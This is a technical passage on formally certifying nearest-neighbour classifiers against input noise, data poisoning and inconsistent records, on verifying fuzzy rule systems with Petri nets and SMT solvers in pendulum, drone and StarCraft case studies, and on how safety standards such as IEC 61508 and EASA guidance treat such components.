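Ranzato and colleagues developed their sound and complete certifier for boxes of this kind. It builds a graph in which each node is a stored example and the links record which examples can come before others when ranked by distance from an input in the box. A path through k nodes represents a candidate set of k nearest neighbours. The certifier collects the winning label of every path that can occur. The classifier is stable if there is only one such label and unstable otherwise.

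In the red and green example, (1, 5) always comes first, (8, 4) second and (9, 4) third. For k = 2, the only possible path runs from (1, 5) to (8, 4). Both points are red, so the label is stable and no tie with green can occur.

Comparing two examples over a whole box is easy, because the difference between their squared Euclidean distances to the input changes at a constant rate with each feature. The program only has to calculate this difference at the corner where it is largest. But comparisons of pairs don't always show what is possible for three or more examples at once.

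The reading is again (0, 0), with an error of up to 2 in each feature, and there is a fault example at (0, 4) and safe examples at (−1, 3) and (1, 3). Every point in the box is closer to at least one safe example than to the fault example. Comparing the fault example with each safe example separately does not show this, because the fault example is closer than (−1, 3) at the corner (2, 2) and closer than (1, 3) at the corner (−2, 2).

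Dividing the box in half solves this. The point (−1, 3) is always closer than the fault in the left half, and (1, 3) is always closer in the right half, so the label is "safe" throughout the box. Along with using their graph, Ranzato and colleagues divide the space into smaller boxes so that their analysis covers the whole region exactly.

They report that the exact method certifies significantly more inputs than earlier techniques and still scales to widely used datasets. The computation required must still grow steeply in the worst case, because the exact problem is hard for some distances and for large k. Completeness is worth the extra computation when a certifier rejects an input. If NAVe can't certify a reading, the engineer doesn't know whether to collect more data or use a more precise certifier. A complete method rejects a reading only when some input within the stated error gets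 a different label, so a more precise certifier won't help.

### When the stored examples are in doubt

So far, we have treated the reading as uncertain and the stored examples as fixed. The examples may also be slightly wrong, since they came from similar sensors.

An interval certificate for errors in the reading also covers errors in the stored examples, without extra computation. The range of distances between an example and a box around the reading is the same as the range between the reading and a box of the same size around the example. So if the interval method certifies a reading with an error of up to 0.1 per feature, the label also stays the same when the reading is exact and every stored example is off by up to 0.1 per feature, even if the examples are off in different directions.

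Certificates that rely on the shared error terms of zonotopes don't carry over in this way. In the one-feature case with examples at 2 and 3, an error of 1 in the reading never changes which example is closer. But if each example can also be off by 1, the first may really be at 3 and the second at 2, which changes the nearest label.

### Counting the votes an attacker can change

Data poisoning is a more serious problem, because a corrupted example can have any features and any label. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, derived a certificate from the vote alone. Suppose the winning label has A votes and the runner-up has B. The label is then certain to stay the same if someone adds, removes or alters no more than

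⌈(A − B + t)/2⌉ − 1

stored examples. The brackets mean rounding up, and t is 1 if a tie between the two labels goes to the current winner and 0 otherwise.

The formula holds because each corrupted example can take at most one vote from the winner and give at most one to the runner-up. With k = 9 and a vote of seven to two for "fault", the certificate covers two corrupted examples, since the vote would still be at least five to four. Three corrupted examples could reverse the decision. With k = 1, the certificate covers none, because an attacker can always plant an example right next to the reading.

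A unanimous vote with an odd k can withstand (k − 1)/2 corrupted examples. Protecting against 1,000 corrupted examples therefore requires a k of at least 2,001, which is useless for rare faults. A fault with only ten recordings can get at most ten votes, so no choice of k can protect that label against more than five corrupted examples. The only remedies are to collect more recordings of that fault or to control better who can change the stored examples.

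The certificate also needs a fixed rule for breaking ties between equally distant examples, and corrupted data must not affect how the rule ranks the clean examples. Jia and colleagues suggest ranking examples by a code computed from each one's contents.

Their results were strong compared with other certified defences, which train many classifiers on different parts of the data and let them vote. One corrupted example can spoil several of those votes, but only one in kNN. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 1,000 corrupted examples, a version of nearest neighbours that counts every example within a fixed radius had a guaranteed accuracy 22.9 per cent higher than one of these defences and 40.8 per cent higher than another.

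Part of this gain came from certifying several inputs together. An attacker who can corrupt three examples may be able to change the label of either of two inputs, but not both. Checking the inputs separately certifies neither, so the guaranteed accuracy is zero, while checking them together shows that at least one keeps its label, which guarantees 50 per cent. With 1,000 corrupted examples on MNIST, the joint check raised the guaranteed accuracy by 15.1 per cent. It works for the fixed-radius version rather than for fixed k, because the neighbours of different inputs interact in more complicated ways when k is fixed.

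### When corrupted data change k itself

The vote-margin certificate assumes that k stays the same. Developers often choose k by cross-validation, which means splitting the stored data into parts, classifying each part using the others, and keeping the k that gives the fewest errors. Li and colleagues point out that a corrupted example can then change a decision even when it is far from the reading. If it changes the best k from 3 to 5, two more neighbours vote, and the label may change.

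One method checks whether removing up to n possibly corrupt training examples could change the prediction. With 60,000 examples and n = 180, there are more than 10⁵³⁰ possible sets to remove, so the method has to avoid trying them all.

The quick check avoids cross-validation by considering every candidate value of k. For each one, it takes the k + n nearest examples and removes up to n that have the winning label, which is the worst case. The prediction is certain if the same label wins for every candidate k, even after these removals. Suppose the candidates are 1 and 3 and up to two examples may be corrupt (n = 2). If the five nearest recordings are all "healthy", at least three healthy ones remain after any two removals, so the label is "healthy" for both values of k.

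If the quick check fails, the program calculates, for each k, how many neighbours someone would have to remove to change the vote. It can then skip every set of removals that includes fewer neighbours than that. For each remaining set, it updates the cross-validation results instead of repeating the whole procedure, and it reports a counterexample if the label changes.

| Dataset | Corrupt examples allowed | Certified | Real change found | Undecided | Average time per input |
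|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% | 19 s |
| Letter | 190 | 5.6% | 94.4% | 0.0% | 4 s |
| MNIST | 180 | 75.0% | 23.0% | 2.0% | 47 s |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 150 | 36.0% | 64.0% | 0.0% | 558 s |

An earlier certifier that couldn't search for counterexamples left 94.5 per cent of inputs undecided on Letter, 25 per cent on MNIST and 64 per cent on CIFAR10. The new method certified almost none of these inputs, but it showed that nearly all of them were vulnerable. The high undecided rate on Letter was therefore due to the classifier and its data, although the earlier result alone could have suggested a weak certifier.

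The method examines each input separately and assumes that the 190 corrupt examples are the ones that matter most for that input, so the figure of 94.4 per cent doesn't mean that an attacker could change nearly all the predictions at once. The number n is also an assumption. Nothing in the data shows that only 190 examples are corrupt, so a safety case has to justify the limit by describing how the data were collected and who had access to them.

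It is simpler for the developers to choose k using separate data that they trust and then keep it fixed. Corrupted examples can then affect only the vote, so the certificate of Jia and colleagues is enough.

Certificates of this kind came later for neural networks, because training spreads each example's influence over many weights. Sabanayagam et al. (2025), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, presented the first exact certificate for a neural network against poisoned training data. It covers corrupted labels and applies to sufficiently wide networks, using an approximation of how they learn. For classifiers that vote, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, argue that earlier guarantees were too conservative because they treated each voter as a black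 box. In kNN, each voter is a single stored example with no internal workings to analyse.

### Records that contradict each other

Sometimes we can tell that data contain errors but not which entries are wrong. For example, two technicians might record different conditions for the same bearing. Fan and Koutris (2022) study kNN on such data using the database concept of a repair, which is a way of cleaning the data so that no contradictions remain. A prediction is certain if kNN gives the same label under every possible repair.

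Thirty recordings with two conflicting labels each can be repaired in more than a billion ways. A program doesn't have to try them all, because the features aren't in dispute, so the k nearest recordings are the same in every repair. If there are only two labels, the program can give each disputed neighbour the label that opposes the current winner and check whether the winner still has the most votes. With k = 5, three undisputed votes for "fault" make the prediction certain, whatever labels the other two neighbours have.

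Other rules are harder to handle. Suppose each motor can have only one sensor and each sensor can be on only one motor, but the records break both rules. Keeping one record may then exclude several others, which affects which other records can be kept, so the program can no longer resolve each conflict separately.

Fan and Koutris consider rules in which some entries determine others, as a recording number determines a label. They prove that a program can check certainty in time that grows polynomially with the amount of data for some sets of such rules, and that the problem is coNP-hard for all the others. Every known method for the hard sets can take exponentially long in the worst case. Developers should therefore check which rules their records have to satisfy before relying on such certificates. They may be able to avoid the hard case by resolving a few disputes by hand.

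### What a certificate covers

A certificate for kNN applies to one input, one region around it and one set of stored examples, with a fixed distance measure, scaling and k. A proof for a reading of 6.0 doesn't cover a reading of 6.5 unless the region includes it. The share of test inputs that get certificates is therefore only an estimate of the share of future readings that would get them. If 299 random readings from the operational profile all get certificates, an engineer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that more than 99 per cent of future readings would too. To find out whether a particular future reading gets one, the engineer has to run the certifier on it.

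A certificate can stay valid when the store changes. Each example has a largest possible distance from a point in the box, and U is the kth smallest of these distances. At least k examples are always within U of the input, so an example that is always farther away than U can never vote. In the red and green example with k = 1, U is 4. Adding an example at (9, 9), which is at least 10 away from every point in the box, leaves the certificate valid as long as the scaling doesn't change.

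The proofs also assume exact arithmetic. To allow for rounding in the detector's program, a certifier can require a gap between the ranges larger than the largest possible rounding error.

None of these methods shows that the label is right. If a technician wrongly recorded nine worn bearings as healthy, a detector with k = 9 may label a similar worn bearing "healthy" by a unanimous vote. The formula of Jia and colleagues then guarantees that this wrong label would survive four further changes to the data.

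## Proving properties of a fuzzy rule base

A fuzzy rule base can be short enough for developers to prove a property for every possible input, whereas a kNN certificate covers one region around one input. For example, they might prove that the motor detector never reports a fault when vibration and temperature are both low. They can also check the rules themselves for mistakes without computing any outputs, which takes less work but proves much less.

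### Checking the rules alone

Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, write the ethical decisions of a care robot as fuzzy rules and check them for four kinds of structural error. In a motor detector, the errors might look like this:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing rule | A rule needs "lubrication is poor", but no sensor or other rule ever establishes it |
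| Contradiction | Two rules have the same conditions, but one concludes "fault" and the other "healthy" |
| Circularity | Wear implies heat, heat implies friction, and friction implies wear |
| Redundancy | One rule repeats another, or adds a condition to it without changing the conclusion |

To find such errors, Dyoub and Lisi turn the rules into a Petri net. This is a diagram with a circle for each statement, such as "risk is low", and a bar for each rule. Arrows lead from a rule's conditions to its bar and from the bar to its conclusion. The check then works as follows:

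1. Split the rules until each has one conclusion and uses only "and" between its conditions.
2. Draw the net and mark the statements that are true at the start.
3. Fire every rule whose conditions all have marks, and mark its conclusion. Repeat this, recording each new set of marks in a graph.
4. Search the graph. A rule that never fires has a condition that nothing establishes, and a loop means that the rules are circular. If two values of the same property have marks at the same time, the rules may contradict each other. The method also flags redundant rules.

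In the example, a patient refuses to take a medicine. Nine rules derive the risk from the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition. Three more choose an action: accept the refusal if the risk is low, try again later if it is medium, and try again now if it is high. When the illness is mild and the patient's mental condition is good, one rule marks "risk is low" and another then marks "accept". The check found no structural errors in the twelve rules.

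Kouzehgar, Badamchizadeh and Khanmohammadi (2013), in *Fuzzy Petri Nets for Human Behavior Verification and Validation*, used the same method on ten rules about how students choose a professor. Two rules had identical conditions, but one concluded that the professor's power to attract students was medium and the other that it was low. The net can't show which is right, so they asked the students and deleted the second rule. This created a new error, because another rule applies only when the power to attract students is low. Nothing establishes this after the deletion, so that rule can never fire. Developers should therefore repeat the check after every repair.

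These categories come from ordinary logic and fit fuzzy rules only roughly. For example, a duplicate rule changes a weighted average, and two rules with different conclusions may be intended to blend. A structural check can list suspicious rules, but someone who knows the application has to review them.

### Why a clean rule base can give a wrong output

Dyoub and Lisi also compared the robot's rules with a reference model of the kind that experts would supply. The reference model also considered the long-term consequences of not taking the medicine, which the rules left out. When the risk is low but these consequences are moderate or serious, the reference model has the robot try again later, whereas under the original rules it would accept the refusal. No structural check could have revealed this omission, because none of the twelve rules refers to long-term consequences.

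After adding the factor, Dyoub and Lisi tried two reference cases. Each rule in their model has a certainty between 0 and 1, and the degree of its conclusion is the lowest degree among its conditions, multiplied by that certainty. In one case, the conclusion "try again later" should have had a degree above 0.7. The conditions of the first rule held to degrees of 0.9 and 0.8, and its certainty was 0.8, so the risk was low to a degree of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. They took this as the final result and concluded that the model still contained an error.

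The second rule's certainty is also 0.8, which by the paper's formula should reduce the result further, to about 0.51. Even if every condition were completely true, the result would be only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so no input could meet the reference. The graph can't show this because it records only whether a statement holds, not to what degree.

If the high–high output were mistyped as 0.1, the motor detector would also pass a structural check, although it would never report a fault. Finding this error requires calculating with the numbers.

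### Asking a solver for a counterexample

An SMT solver is a program that decides whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. To prove a requirement with one, a developer goes through these steps:

1. Restrict the fuzzy system so that its output follows a simple formula in each region of the input space.
2. Write the requirement as a statement about all inputs.
3. Negate it, which gives a description of an input that breaks the requirement.
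4. Ask the solver for such an input.

If the solver proves that there is none, the requirement holds for every input. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample.

The four-rule motor detector computes its score with the single formula 0.2a + 0.2b + 0.6ab, where a is vibration and b is temperature. Suppose the score must be below 0.5 whenever both inputs are at most 0.5. The solver looks for values of a and b between 0 and 0.5 that give a score of at least 0.5. There are none, because the highest score in that range is 0.35, when both inputs are 0.5. The margin of 0.15 also leaves plenty of room for rounding errors in the device.

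A stronger requirement is "if vibration is below 0.5, the score is below 0.5". It fails at a reading discussed earlier, a = 0.4 and b = 1, where the score is 0.52.

The counterexample could mean that either the rules or the requirement should change. If a very hot motor ought to trigger an early alarm, the requirement is too strong, and limiting it to temperatures of at most 0.8 makes it true. If the requirement is right, the output of the low–high rule has to fall from 0.2 to 0, because any higher value leaves a counterexample just below a = 0.5 at full temperature. That change would move the boundary for a very hot motor from a vibration of 0.375 to 0.5.

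A detector whose score is always zero meets both requirements, so a developer also has to state when the detector must report a fault. For example, the requirement "if both inputs are at least 0.8, the score is at least 0.5" holds for the four rules, since the lowest score in that region is about 0.70.

Some requirements can be proved without a solver. In a complete table of this form, the score never falls as vibration rises if no rule's output falls when "low vibration" becomes "high vibration" and the other conditions stay the same. Checking this for the motor detector takes two comparisons: 0 with 0.2, and 0.2 with 1.

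### Which fuzzy systems fit the method

Arnett, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Fuzzy Logic Controller Stability Analysis Using a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Approach*, list the restrictions that they used:

- Membership functions are triangles, and each triangle ends where its neighbours peak.
- The system multiplies degrees to compute "and".
- The output is a weighted average that uses only the centre of each output label.
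- Inputs outside the normal range count as the nearest value inside it.

As in the motor detector, the degrees then add up to 1, so no division is needed. Between neighbouring peaks, the output for two inputs x and y has the form K₁x + K₂y + K₁₂xy + K₀, where the constants depend on the region. Because of the last restriction, a proof for the normal range covers every possible reading, but the system also treats an absurd reading from a broken sensor as an ordinary high one.

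Other designs can be harder to check. Taking the smallest membership degree instead of multiplying the degrees creates more regions and leaves a fraction. The developer can remove the fraction by multiplying both sides of the condition by the total firing strength. Bell-shaped membership functions contain exponentials, which many solvers can't handle exactly. A developer can replace them with triangles or polynomials, but the proof then applies to the original functions only if the developer also bounds the difference between the two versions.

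Even with all these restrictions, the solver must handle products of inputs. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) uses the same negate-and-solve procedure on collections of decision trees, where the arithmetic is linear and the solver always reaches an answer. With products, a definite answer still exists in principle, but finding it can take extremely long, and a solver may stop with "unknown", which neither proves nor disproves the property.

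### The pendulum: a failed proof is not a failure

Arnett and colleagues applied the method to a controller that uses torque to keep a pendulum upright. Its inputs are the error in the pendulum's angle and the rate at which that error changes. Each input has seven labels, which gives 49 rules and 6 × 6 = 36 regions. In simulation, the controller responded and settled faster than a conventional linear one.

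One requirement was negative feedback, meaning the controller never pushes the pendulum further in the direction it is already falling. The solver Z3 proved this in all 36 regions. To test the method, Arnett and colleagues inserted a bad rule, and Z3 identified the region where it broke the requirement.

This result proves less than it may seem to, because the requirement applies only when the error and its rate have the same sign. When the pendulum is already swinging back towards upright, the right torque depends on how fast it is moving, and the requirement doesn't constrain it. If the label "zero" peaks at zero, this leaves half of the 36 regions unconstrained. In the other half, a reviewer could almost see the result from the rule table, because every rule that can fire there outputs either a torque towards upright or no torque, and an average of such outputs can't push the wrong way.

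The other requirement, stability, was much harder to prove. A common way to prove it is to find a function V, similar to energy, that is zero when the pendulum is at rest in the upright position and positive otherwise. If V never increases as the pendulum moves, a pendulum that starts close enough to upright stays close to it. For an angle θ and a speed ω, Arnett and colleagues chose

V = ½ω² + c(1 − cos θ),

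with c = 243 for the fuzzy controller and 334 for the linear one. In simulation, V never increased at any of the points they tried. Z3 nevertheless found combinations of angle and speed at which it did, for both controllers. For the fuzzy controller, they were in eight of the 36 regions.

The published equations show how the simulation could miss such points. With the linear controller, V changes at a rate of 3ω(116.2 sin θ − 113θ − 7.6ω). At an angle of 0.1 radians and a speed of 0.02 radians per second, this is about +0.009, so V is increasing. The violations occur only at speeds below about 0.05, but the tested range extends to 1.628. They fill less than 1 per cent of the range, so an evenly spaced grid of test points can easily skip them.

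The violations don't show that either controller is unstable, because a different function may still work. For the linear controller, one does. The function

½ω² + 169.5θ² − 14.7(1 − cos θ)

is also zero only at rest in the upright position, and its rate of change is −22.8ω², which is never positive. The linear controller is therefore stable although it failed the test with the first function. A draft of the pendulum paper used yet another function for the fuzzy controller and found violations in only two regions.

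Nobody has published a suitable function for the fuzzy controller, so its stability remains unproven. Arnett and colleagues ran 5,000 more simulations starting in the eight regions, and the results suggested that the controller was stable. They also tried to find the constants in V with a solver, but the result was inconclusive.

Other researchers have automated the search for such functions. *Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming* (2020) describes a program that evolves candidates, guided by tests on sample points. A candidate gets the full score only when an SMT solver has proved every condition. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models propose the candidates, and an SMT solver or the proof checker Lean verifies them. A poor proposal wastes time but can't lead to a false proof, because the check doesn't depend on how the candidate was produced.

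The pendulum proof also had to include physics. Z3 can't handle sines, so Arnett and colleagues replaced sin θ with θ − θ³/6 + θ⁵/120. Within the range they studied, about 7 degrees either side of upright, the error is below one ten-billionth. A strict certifier could add this error as another unknown and have the solver search for its worst value. A larger concern is that the equations describe a pendulum that weighs exactly 1 kilogram and is exactly 1 metre long, without friction or delay.

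### The drones: right decisions and two collisions

In *A Fuzzy Logic Approach for Separation Assurance and Collision Avoidance*, Cook, Arnett and Cohen (2017) designed two layers of protection for small drones. A ground system predicts when two drones will come within about 185 metres of each other and diverts one of them. If that fails, each drone avoids the other by itself, without communicating. They count any approach within 60 metres horizontally and 50 feet vertically as a collision.

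On board, ordinary logic first chooses one of four actions: pass in front, pass behind, turn left or turn right. For the first two, a fuzzy controller sets the turn rate from the other drone's relative heading, its distance and the two drones' closing speed.

Cook and colleagues wrote requirements for pairs of drones that can see each other. For example, if one passes in front, the other must pass behind, and two drones that meet head-on must both turn left or both turn right. They checked the logic with JKind, a model checker, which searches all the states a system can reach. During development, JKind found a case where two drones on opposite headings, offset sideways by five quadrillionths of a degree, turned towards each other, one left and the other right. A condition in the code had wrongly excluded a boundary value. Random tests would almost certainly have missed that offset. The final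 version met every requirement.

Z3 also proved that the fuzzy controllers always turn in the correct direction, and this proof is short enough to repeat by hand. Let h be the other drone's relative heading as a fraction of a full circle, so that 0.5 means head-on. Let p be a number from 0 to 1 that is higher when the drones are closer and closing faster. For headings below 0.5, the controller for passing in front sets the turn rate to

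(1 + p(1 − 4h)) / 2.

Since h is below 0.5, the term 1 − 4h is above −1. Since p is at most 1, the result is always positive, which means a left turn, as required.

The proof doesn't show that the drone turns fast enough. When the relative heading is 176 degrees, almost head-on, and the drones are closing at full speed, the formula gives 50 per cent of the maximum turn rate at 185 metres but only about 21 per cent at 74 metres. The commanded turn rate therefore falls as the drones get closer. Cook and colleagues found the turn rates too low to avoid some collisions, especially head-on ones, and multiplied them by 1.58. The proof of direction doesn't depend on this multiplier, so it also holds for the version that turned too slowly. In separate tests of the final version, two fixed-wing drones meeting head-on missed each other by 60.8 metres, just outside the collision limit.

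Cook and colleagues then simulated many drones flying missions over Ohio, with the ground system switched off. In 25,116 flight hours, the drones made 8,252 avoidance manoeuvres and collided twice, so avoidance was 99.98 per cent effective.

Both collisions happened the same way. Two drones flew side by side and correctly turned away from each other. Each drone can sense only the half-circle in front of it, so the turn took the other drone out of view. The drones have no memory, so each went back to its navigation controller, which turned it towards its destination and therefore towards the other drone. The navigation controller turned more sharply than the avoidance controller, so repeating this cycle brought the drones within 60 metres of each other.

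No step in this sequence contradicts the proof, because the avoidance logic selected the correct action whenever it detected another drone. The proof covers one decision at a time, but the collisions resulted from a sequence of decisions and involved the sensors and a second controller. To rule out such collisions, Cook and colleagues would have had to prove something like "two drones never come within 60 metres of each other", which would require a model of how the drones move and what their sensors can detect.

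The proof also covers only pairs of drones. When several others are nearby, a drone calculates a turn rate for each and averages them. If one rate is for a left turn and another is for an equally sharp right turn, they average to zero and the drone flies straight on, although each turn is correct for its own pair.

With the ground system on, there were no collisions in 9,277 flight hours, which Cook and colleagues describe as 100 per cent effective. The system may well help, but this result is weak evidence for it, because at the earlier rate of two collisions in 25,116 hours there was about a 48 per cent chance of seeing none in that time anyway. Drones came within 185 metres of each other slightly more often with the system on (0.39 times per flight hour) than without it (0.33). The paper gives the collision rate without the system as 7.96 × 10⁻¹⁵ per hour, which is a misprint. Two collisions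 in 25,116 hours is 7.96 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, so the printed figure is ten billion times too low.

### StarCraft 2: finding and repairing violations

*Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game* is closer to the usual way of building a fuzzy classifier, because a genetic algorithm tuned the rules and membership functions. The system controls a few soldiers, a medical aircraft and a tank against 16 alien attackers in StarCraft 2. After about 9,000 simulated battles, the best version usually won with some of its soldiers alive. Its developers then checked it against four written requirements, with these results:

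| Requirement | After training |
|---|---|
| Give a healthy soldier who isn't under attack a very low priority for healing | violated |
| Don't send a second soldier to shoot at a nearly dead target | met |
| If a shot would also hit a weakened friendly soldier, fire only if it does very high damage to the enemy | violated |
| Never fire if the shot would hit any friendly unit | violated |

The counterexamples helped with the repairs. For the first requirement, the solver returned a soldier with full health and no incoming damage, whose healing priority was 0.3 when it had to be below 0.25. Only one rule fires for that input, and changing its conclusion from "low" to "very low" fixed the violation.

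The third requirement involves the tank's tree, whose three nodes rate a shot's effectiveness, rate its safety, and combine the two ratings into a bid. In the counterexample, both ratings were 0.5 and the bid was 0.55, just above the level at which the tank fires. The developers could have changed any of the nodes, but they lowered the outputs of the safety node, which kept the meaning of the ratings intact. A new check confirmed that the requirement held for all inputs.

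A system can meet a formal requirement that omits an important case. The formal version of the third requirement defines "weakened" as between 15 and 40 per cent of full health, so it doesn't cover soldiers below 15 per cent. In a battle with the repaired system, the tank killed a nearly dead soldier along with the attackers around him, and the requirement allowed this. Presumably nobody meant to give the weakest soldiers less protection, but a solver checks only the formula.

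The fourth requirement caused a different problem. The developers adjusted the rules by hand until the solver proved that the tank would never hit a friendly unit. In the test battle, the tank then held its fire while the attackers gathered around a soldier. All the soldiers died, and the battle was lost because the tank can't hit targets right next to it. Accepting a worse result in exchange for safety may sometimes be right for a safety-related product, but a developer can discover such a drawback only by running the repaired system, because the proof covers only the tree. The developers write that modelling parts of the game would allow stronger claims, such as a guaranteed minimum number of survivors, but would be much harder.

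Ernest, Arnett and Phillips, who wrote the paper, all worked for Thales Avionics, which sells the two software packages they used. The paper calls the packages the best available of their kind. Neither the trained system nor the software is public, so outsiders can't repeat the proofs. This doesn't make the proofs wrong, and the paper openly reports the three violations and the lost battle. But a certifier would need the rules, or an independent check, before relying on the result.

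### How the work grows

With six inputs instead of two, the pendulum controller would have 46,656 regions to check instead of 36, and the formula in each could have up to 64 terms.

A tree needs far fewer rules than a single table (150 instead of about 39 million for the StarCraft system), but it may not reduce the solver's work. The tank's tree has three nodes with 25 rules each, while a single table with the same four inputs would have 625 rules. If the nodes meet the restrictions above, each has 16 regions, so the tree has up to 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 combinations of regions, compared with 256 regions for the single table. Many of these combinations may be impossible, and a good solver can discard those quickly.

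A developer can also check a tree one node at a time. For example, after proving that the safety rating stays below 0.4 in some situation, the developer can check the next node using that limit alone. This is sound and much faster, but it can fail to prove some true properties because it ignores that the two ratings depend on the same battlefield, just as the interval method for kNN ignores that two distances depend on the same reading.

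For a classifier that only reports a label, the work may end there, because a requirement such as "no reading above 11 gets the label 'healthy'" involves only the classifier. The pendulum and drone systems are controllers, whose outputs change their later inputs, so their most important requirements involve physics. A classifier's label can also have physical consequences. If the detector shuts down the motor and the motor then cools, proving a requirement about what happens next also takes a model of the motor.

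### Is there an accepted method?

Arnett and colleagues wrote in 2017 that "standard methods have not been adopted" for showing that fuzzy controllers are stable. In the draft of that paper, they made the broader claim that "no solutions have been accepted" for verifying and validating such controllers. In 2023, the StarCraft paper, which Arnett co-wrote, listed the ability to be formally verified among the established properties of fuzzy systems.

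These statements can all be true, because a method can exist without being accepted. Research on verifying fuzzy rules began long before 2017, and Smith and Kandel's work on coverage dates from 1995. The later studies add evidence that solvers can prove specific requirements for small systems of a restricted form. None of them reports that an authority accepted such a proof. They also leave the 2017 paper's problem unresolved, since the pendulum controller's stability remains unproven.

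Researchers outside this group are more cautious. Zhao, Li and colleagues write in *Symbolic Verification of Fuzzy Logic Models* (2023) that fuzzy models can be difficult to verify. They treat the model as a program and run it on symbols instead of numbers, and they describe this as ongoing work with promising early results. Silva and colleagues knew of no readily available tools that let domain experts model and verify the structure of a fuzzy system at a high level. In *Formal Verification of a Fuzzy Rule-Based Classifier Using the Prototype Verification System* (2018), Gebreyohannes, Karimoddini and colleagues studied a classifier instead of a controller, using a theorem prover to check that the classification procedure follows its design. This helps to show that the code implements the algorithm, but not that a particular set of rules is right.

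There are also fewer independent successes than papers, because Arnett worked on all three of the studies described here. Cohen, who co-wrote the drone study, also helped develop the jet-engine tree. That tree's structure would suit such proofs, but Henry and colleagues state that they did not run a solver.

Developers can formally prove properties of decision trees and neural networks as well as fuzzy systems. The advantage of a small fuzzy system is that outsiders can repeat the proof if its developers publish the formulas. Cook and colleagues published theirs, so anyone can check in a few lines that the drones turn the right way and see how slowly they turn.

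## What safety standards ask, and protection while the system runs

An authority judges a proof or a test result against written rules, and many of the rules for learned and rule-based components are still drafts. In late 2026, the main documents treat kNN and fuzzy logic as follows:

| Document | Status | kNN | Fuzzy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, on safety-related electronics | Published standard | Covered if it performs a safety function | Covered if they perform a safety function |
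| ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI in such electronics | Published guidance | Depends on how well existing methods fit | Depends on how well existing methods fit |
| NPA 2025-07, on AI in European aviation | Proposed rules | Covered | Covered if learned from data |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03, also on European aviation | Draft guidance | Covered | Probably covered, except for simple hand-written programs |
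| EU AI Act | Law in force | Probably covered | Covered if learned from data, unclear if hand-written |

### Industrial safety standards

Whether IEC 61508 applies depends on what a system does, whatever algorithm it uses. According to *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), it or one of its sister standards applies to any electronic system with a safety function. A detector that stops a motor to protect people is therefore covered, while one that only helps to plan maintenance may not be. The standard isn't a law, but laws, contracts and authorities can require it.

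Safety standards treat random faults and systematic errors differently. Developers calculate the probability of random faults, such as a worn-out component, and must keep it within a permitted maximum. For systematic errors, which are mistakes in the design, they must use methods that help avoid them. A wrong fuzzy rule or a mislabelled nearest-neighbour example is a systematic error, because every copy of the product contains it.

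ISO and IEC have added guidance for AI and are preparing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) explains how the guidance works. Developers first determine the usage level, which describes the AI's role in the safety-related system, and then the technology class. Existing methods are enough to develop and review a class I system, only partly enough for class II, and unsuitable for class III. The four-rule motor detector probably belongs in class I. A kNN detector with 60,000 examples fits class II better, because existing methods can check its code but can't fully check how its data affect its output.

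The hydrogen system avoids most of the difficulty because of its usage level. Its AI predicts how leaking gas will spread and shows the result to operators, while a separate emergency shutdown runs on conventional safety logic. At this usage level, developers can apply existing measures and even update the model during operation. However, the AI's accuracy does not support the safety claim for the automatic shutdown, and a wrong prediction can still do harm if it leads an operator to wait.

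### Why a hardware calculation doesn't check the rules

In *Functional Safety of FPGA Fuzzy Logic Controller*, Bsiss and Benaissa applied IEC 61508's calculation for random faults to a fuzzy controller on a programmable chip. Two copies of the controller run side by side, and the system cuts the power to its outputs if a self-test finds a dangerous fault, such as a difference between the copies' results. They calculated an average probability of 0.0027 that the system can't perform its safety function when needed. This meets safety integrity level 2, the second lowest of four, which covers probabilities from 0.001 to 0.01.

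The power supply contributes 0.0022 of the 0.00274 probability of failure on demand, and the two fuzzy controllers contribute only 0.000007. The components in the published table add up to 0.00266 instead of 0.00274, but the difference doesn't change the safety level. The paper's conclusion also gives the result as a probability per hour, which would mean a failure about every 15 days, but the method calculates a probability per demand.

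The calculation depends on hardware failure rates, repair times, the time between tests and the share of failures that self-tests detect, but not on the rules. Suppose the motor detector ran on this hardware with the high–high output mistyped as 0.1 instead of 1. Both copies would compute the same low score, so the comparison would find no difference. The calculated probability would still be 0.0027, although the detector would miss every failing motor.

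Running two copies protects against faults that affect only one of them. Bsiss and Benaissa assume that 2 per cent of hardware failures affect both copies at once. A wrong rule always affects both, because each copy contains it.

### European and American aviation

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published NPA 2025-07, a proposal it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act. A second proposal is meant to connect these specifications to the existing rules for each area of aviation. Unmanned Airspace, a news site, reports that the first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, with knowledge-based systems to follow. kNN is covered because it learns from labelled examples. An EASA chart published by ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, gives regression and clustering as examples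 of machine learning, so the category extends beyond neural networks.

Fuzzy rules learned from data belong to the same category. For rules that experts write, the more relevant document is EASA's Concept Paper, which Proposed Issue 03 extends to symbolic AI (EASA, 2026). The consultation on this draft closed in August 2026. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post about its opening chapters, the draft distinguishes systems that reason from a knowledge base from traditional programs whose rules are all hand-written and traceable. A fuzzy detector resembles both, because its engine combines rules to reach a conclusion that no single rule contains, but the four-rule detector also reduces to one short formula. A developer would have to ask EASA which category applies.

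In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says it expects developers to state the conditions in which the system will operate and show that it works safely and reliably within them. They also have to explain how they selected, labelled and protected the data, show that the data are representative, test robustness, and monitor performance in service. For kNN, the records of who labelled each example are therefore design evidence.

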